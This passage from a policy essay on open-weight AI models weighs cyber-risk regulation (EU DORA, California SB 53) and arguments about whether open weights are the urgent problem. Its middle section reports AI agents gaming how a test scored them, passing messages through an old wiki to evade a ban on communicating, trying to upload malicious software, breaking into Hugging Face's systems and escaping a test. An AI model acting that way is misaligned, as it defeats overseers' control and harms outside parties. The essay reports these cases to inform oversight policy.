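The European Union already has such duties for finance. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, banks and insurers must manage the risks in their computer systems, report serious incidents to supervisors and check their suppliers. The most important banks and insurers must also undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. That interval is more than five times the longest recent estimate of the lag in hacking ability, so a bank could pass its test and then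 face hacking abilities that the test had not simulated. Supervisors could order an extra test whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

AI can also help defenders. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A small savings bank could probably get similar help from an open-weight model if it had staff who could run one.

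The main shared weakness is the supplier. If ten banks use the same payroll company or login software, a break-in at that company can affect all ten, however carefully each guards its own network. This is why the EU law lets supervisors examine technology companies that many financial firms depend on. Identical defenses create a similar risk, because if every bank tests itself with the same AI tool, any flaw the tool fails to detect will go unnoticed at all of them.

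Stopping the maker of an attack tool offers little protection once the tool is public. After the Korean breaches, the developer of ARTEX, the program the attackers reportedly used, announced that criminals had abused it and that public updates would end. As Park notes, people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. The banks still had to fix their own systems.

### Rules inside the developer's own company

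Open weights do not weaken rules against harm from a developer's own systems, such as the Hugging Face break-in. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part to find out how a test was scoring them. In other cases, some agents passed messages through an old wiki site when they were not supposed to communicate, and others tried to upload malicious software to a public repository.

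California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has three tools for this purpose besides the public reports it requires when a model comes out. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers also may not punish employees who work on these risks if they warn the authorities about a serious danger, and large developers must provide an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours.

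If one laboratory reports that its agents escaped through a badly configured test, others can check their own tests for the same mistake. Safety reports also commit a company to a public account of its precautions, which investigators can later compare with what it did.

The definition of an incident can leave out important events. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue it had no duty to report it. A better definition would cover any case where a model enters an outside system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

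All three tools can fail together if the company doesn't notice the problem. It can't report an incident it hasn't detected, its safety summary will omit the danger, and no employee will know enough to raise the alarm. Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the break-in on its own systems. Whistleblower protection helps when managers know about a danger and keep quiet, but outside auditors or reports from victims are more useful when nobody inside knows. California can enforce the rules against companies that do business there, but a foreign laboratory with little to lose in the state could ignore them.

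These rules do little about misuse of weights that a company has already published. They can help the public learn what the company knew about the model before publishing it, but not what other people are doing with it.

### Whether open weights are the urgent problem

In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 24 November 2026, danielms (2026) argues that the dispute over open-weight models is a distraction. The writer, who discloses working for a company that serves such models, sees the greatest current danger as AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. The post argues that today's open-weight models are not capable enough to start that process, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to use them for it. It describes the leading companies' private models as far ahead, and danielms thinks the gap in AI research ability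 is probably widening. The post proposes that governments stop those companies from developing more advanced AI, which would not require a ban on open weights.

The argument fits the distinction between misuse and harm from a developer's own systems. It gives a reason to prioritize rules on companies' internal conduct, since leading laboratories' own models can do things months before open-weight models can. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who describes himself as neutral on the question, reaches a similar view of the danger that AI systems might seize control. It argues that if the closed models are safe and an open one is not, the closed ones have about six months to warn people and prepare. But the closed models may not be safe, because the same post says that nobody currently knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

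But danielms's case concerns AI that escapes control. A hospital that loses its files to a criminal is still harmed, even if a worse danger exists elsewhere. The risk from misuse depends on whether defenders can keep up, and security specialists disagree about that. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have the advantage because there are more of them, they have more computing power, and they control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. In his view, well-funded attackers could already break into almost any organization, so AI adds less to what they can do. He also points out that criminals have had AI for several years that can write convincing deceptive messages, and it hasn't transformed their business.

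Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, similarly argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been published with open weights in April, because little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his claim but says he is nervous about it. By "fine" he now means an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since a criminal with the Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to visit the page.

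A rise in published flaws may partly mean that defenders are finding more, and it doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. Still, the advantages Saxe describes help only once someone uses them. Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but by November maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In the Firefox experiment, the model took hours or days to turn a published fix into an attack. Defenders may well win in the long run, once companies check new code with AI before releasing it. For now, they also have to repair decades of older code, which attackers can search with a model they run themselves.

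If the leading companies stopped development, as danielms proposes, open-weight developers would probably still catch up with the abilities that closed models already have, but there would be fewer new ones to catch up with. Maintainers' backlogs would then grow more slowly, but they would still need people to check the reports, write the fixes and persuade users to install them.
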